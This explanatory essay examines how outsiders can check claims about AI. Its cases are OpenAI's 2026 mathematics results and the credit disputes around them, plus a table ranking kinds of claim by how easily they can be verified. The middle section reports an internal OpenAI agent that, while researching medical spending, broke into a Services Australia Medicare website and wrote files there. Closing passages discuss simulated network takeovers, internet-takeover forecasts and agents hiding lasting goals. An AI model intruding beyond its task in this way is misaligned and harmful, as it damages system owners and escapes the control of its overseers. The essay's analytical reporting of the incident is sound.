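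On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that the problems had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Howlett reported in Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that specialists soon found otherwise. One of the results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the central argument of this result came from a paper he had published with a collaborator in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new. He called this research misconduct.

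Another of the ten showed that at least one *group*, an abstract structure mathematicians use to study symmetry, cannot be closely imitated in a particular way by simpler ones. The key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, still called the result creative. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit, and blamed a "big PR machine" aimed at sounding as impressive as possible. OpenAI corrected its wording.

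Miller has a stake in this dispute because he is asking for credit, but his complaint is as easy to check as Bloom's was, since anyone who knows the subject can compare the two papers. OpenAI's "no progress" claim in August 2026 was much the same mistake as Weil's "previously unsolved" claim ten months earlier. Both were false statements about the history of a problem, made by people who wanted an AI's work to look as new as possible, and the literature refuted both. Unlike in October 2025, however, the mathematics itself was new in August.

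Other complaints are harder to settle. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. A dispute over credit overshadowed the solution, according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026), and OpenAI denied any ties to the other research in question. Credit depends on who knew what and when, which a proof checker can't determine, and much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own records.

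Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied questions related to the Unique Games Conjecture for seven years, and in 2026 he and two doctoral students proved a weaker relative of it, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. On 11 September friends told him of a rumour that OpenAI had proved the main conjecture. As a precaution, his team published a 95-page draft three days later, with a note on the first page saying that the mathematics was complete but the text still needed work. OpenAI's stronger proof came out on 6 October, so the draft's date shows that the team did not need it.

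On the day the rumour reached Minzer, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration on what they called a "severe misalignment" between the AI industry and their field. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In a reply on the same page, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would not age well. He pointed out that mathematicians already accept results that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages.

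OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the October release. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing their private models on hard mathematical problems, according to Сизов (2026) in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, which draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI did not agree. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that continuing such tests was important for developing tools that speed up science, and promised better citations and clearer writing in future.

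A proof also leaves open what the achievement means for AI in general. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote that the new system might be a step towards general intelligence or merely a clever use of Lean in a subject where computers can check the answers. His doubt is reasonable, because a model can practise on problems that a computer can mark, and few other kinds of work offer that. He was less careful when he wrote that the public knew nothing about the failure rate. OpenAI had published figures on how many problems it attempted, which show that most attempts failed.

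### A break-in that the victim confirmed

Risk claims are harder to check than theorems, but some of the events people warned about have now happened, and those affected could examine the damage. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at an Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the government body that runs the country's public health insurance.

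The Australian parliament has since published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency's security staff, with help from penetration testers, confirmed the weakness OpenAI had described.

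The table compares what the company and the Australian authorities said. The authorities' statements come from Information Age, Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), the AI Incident Database and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Question | OpenAI | Australian authorities |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent get in? | It made the server carry out instructions sent through the public website, without a password | The vulnerability existed |
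| What did it read? | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files | Public and non-public files |
| Did it change anything? | It created a small test file | It wrote files to an internal server |
| Did it see personal data? | No evidence that it did | None believed to have been accessed |

The two accounts agree on all the main points, although OpenAI had reason to play the incident down and the government had reason to stress it, because it was planning an AI safety law. But the government also had to admit that one of its websites was insecure and that its staff had overlooked a warning. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach. The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026) reported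 that he also thought other government systems might have been affected.

This confirms more than a laboratory test could, because the agent broke into a real server while doing routine research, and nobody had asked it to break into anything. The claim that AI agents sometimes commit serious intrusions while pursuing harmless goals no longer depends on the word of people who work for AI companies.

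The confirmation has limits, though. Only OpenAI can see the agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning, so outsiders have to rely on the company to explain why the agent went so far. They also depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach. Services Australia read the email twelve weeks after the break-in, and the published timeline gives no sign that the agency had noticed anything by itself. If a company does not look for such incidents, or finds one and keeps quiet, the victim may never know there is anything to check. Finally, an event that turns up in a search of billions of runs may be very rare, but companies run their agents billions of times, so even very rare events can still happen.

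### Which claims outsiders can check

The table ranks kinds of claim from the easiest to check to the hardest. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

| Kind of claim | Example | What can settle it | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a computer-checked proof | The Unique Games Conjecture | A program that anybody can run | Almost nothing, once someone has compared the formal statement with the original |
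| A flaw in a program or code | HAWK, Firefox | Experts or maintainers repeat the attack | How much people helped, and how often the model failed |
| A past incident | The Medicare breach | The victim examines its own systems | Why it happened, and how many similar cases nobody reported |
| Performance on a test | AISI's simulated network | An outsider with access to the model runs the test | Whether the result holds in real conditions |
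| Originality | "Previously unsolved" | One earlier paper can refute it | That nobody has overlooked such a paper |
| The benefit of a precaution | Withholding GPT-2 prevented misuse | A comparison with a case where nobody took the precaution | What would have happened otherwise |
| A forecast with a near date | A swarm of agents takes over the internet within a year | Waiting | How likely it was beforehand |
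| A forecast of extinction | A chance above 10% within a decade | Nothing, until it is too late | Nearly everything |

Claims of originality are much easier to refute than to confirm. Barreto's claim about Problem 333 was refuted within a few hours. His solution to Problem 728 looks new because many people have searched for an earlier one without success, but each further search adds less confidence than the last.

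A claim's place in the table has little to do with its importance. Few people outside mathematics would change their plans because of the Unique Games Conjecture, while a 10% chance of extinction would matter more than anything else in the table. Interested parties therefore have the most freedom to say what suits them on the gravest subject, whether they proclaim the danger or call it a hoax.

### From a confirmed capability to a catastrophe

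Evidence for a claim near the top of the table does not establish one near the bottom. AISI confirmed that Mythos can take over a simulated company network, while Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

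Simple arithmetic shows how much a confirmed capability should change a reader's mind. Suppose she thinks that a takeover of the internet requires four things, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. Agents can break into weakly defended networks (50%).
2. They can also break into well-defended ones (40%).
3. Some agents try to spread without anyone telling them to (30%).
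4. People fail to stop them in time (20%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1.2%. If AISI's report convinces her of the first condition, the total rises to 2.4%. The Medicare breach is some evidence for the third, because the agent went where nobody had sent it, although it did not try to spread. If the breach raises that figure from 30% to 60%, the total becomes 4.8%. Her estimate is now four times what it was, but she should still think the takeover probably won't happen. The numbers are invented, and good evidence for one condition may make another more likely. A model that learns to beat weak defences this year may learn to beat strong ones next year, as the progress on Cooling Tower suggests.

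Critics of the warnings sometimes make the reverse mistake of concluding that a capability was hype because no disaster followed. GPT-2 wrote as well as OpenAI said it did, even though the wave of fake news did not come. Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities were real whether or not any criminal ever exploited one. A model that finds flaws for defenders first may even prevent the attacks its makers warned of, which would make the warning seem unfounded.

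A reader would learn very little about the risk of extinction even by waiting. Suppose she thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Survival has a probability of 90% on the first view and 99% on the second, so if humanity is still here in ten years, she should lower her belief in the higher figure only from 50% to 48%. She would learn much more from testing the steps that are supposed to lead to disaster. Hubinger's argument implies that long training on real-world tasks will give agents lasting goals, which they then hide. Researchers can look for such goals in the agents that companies are training now.
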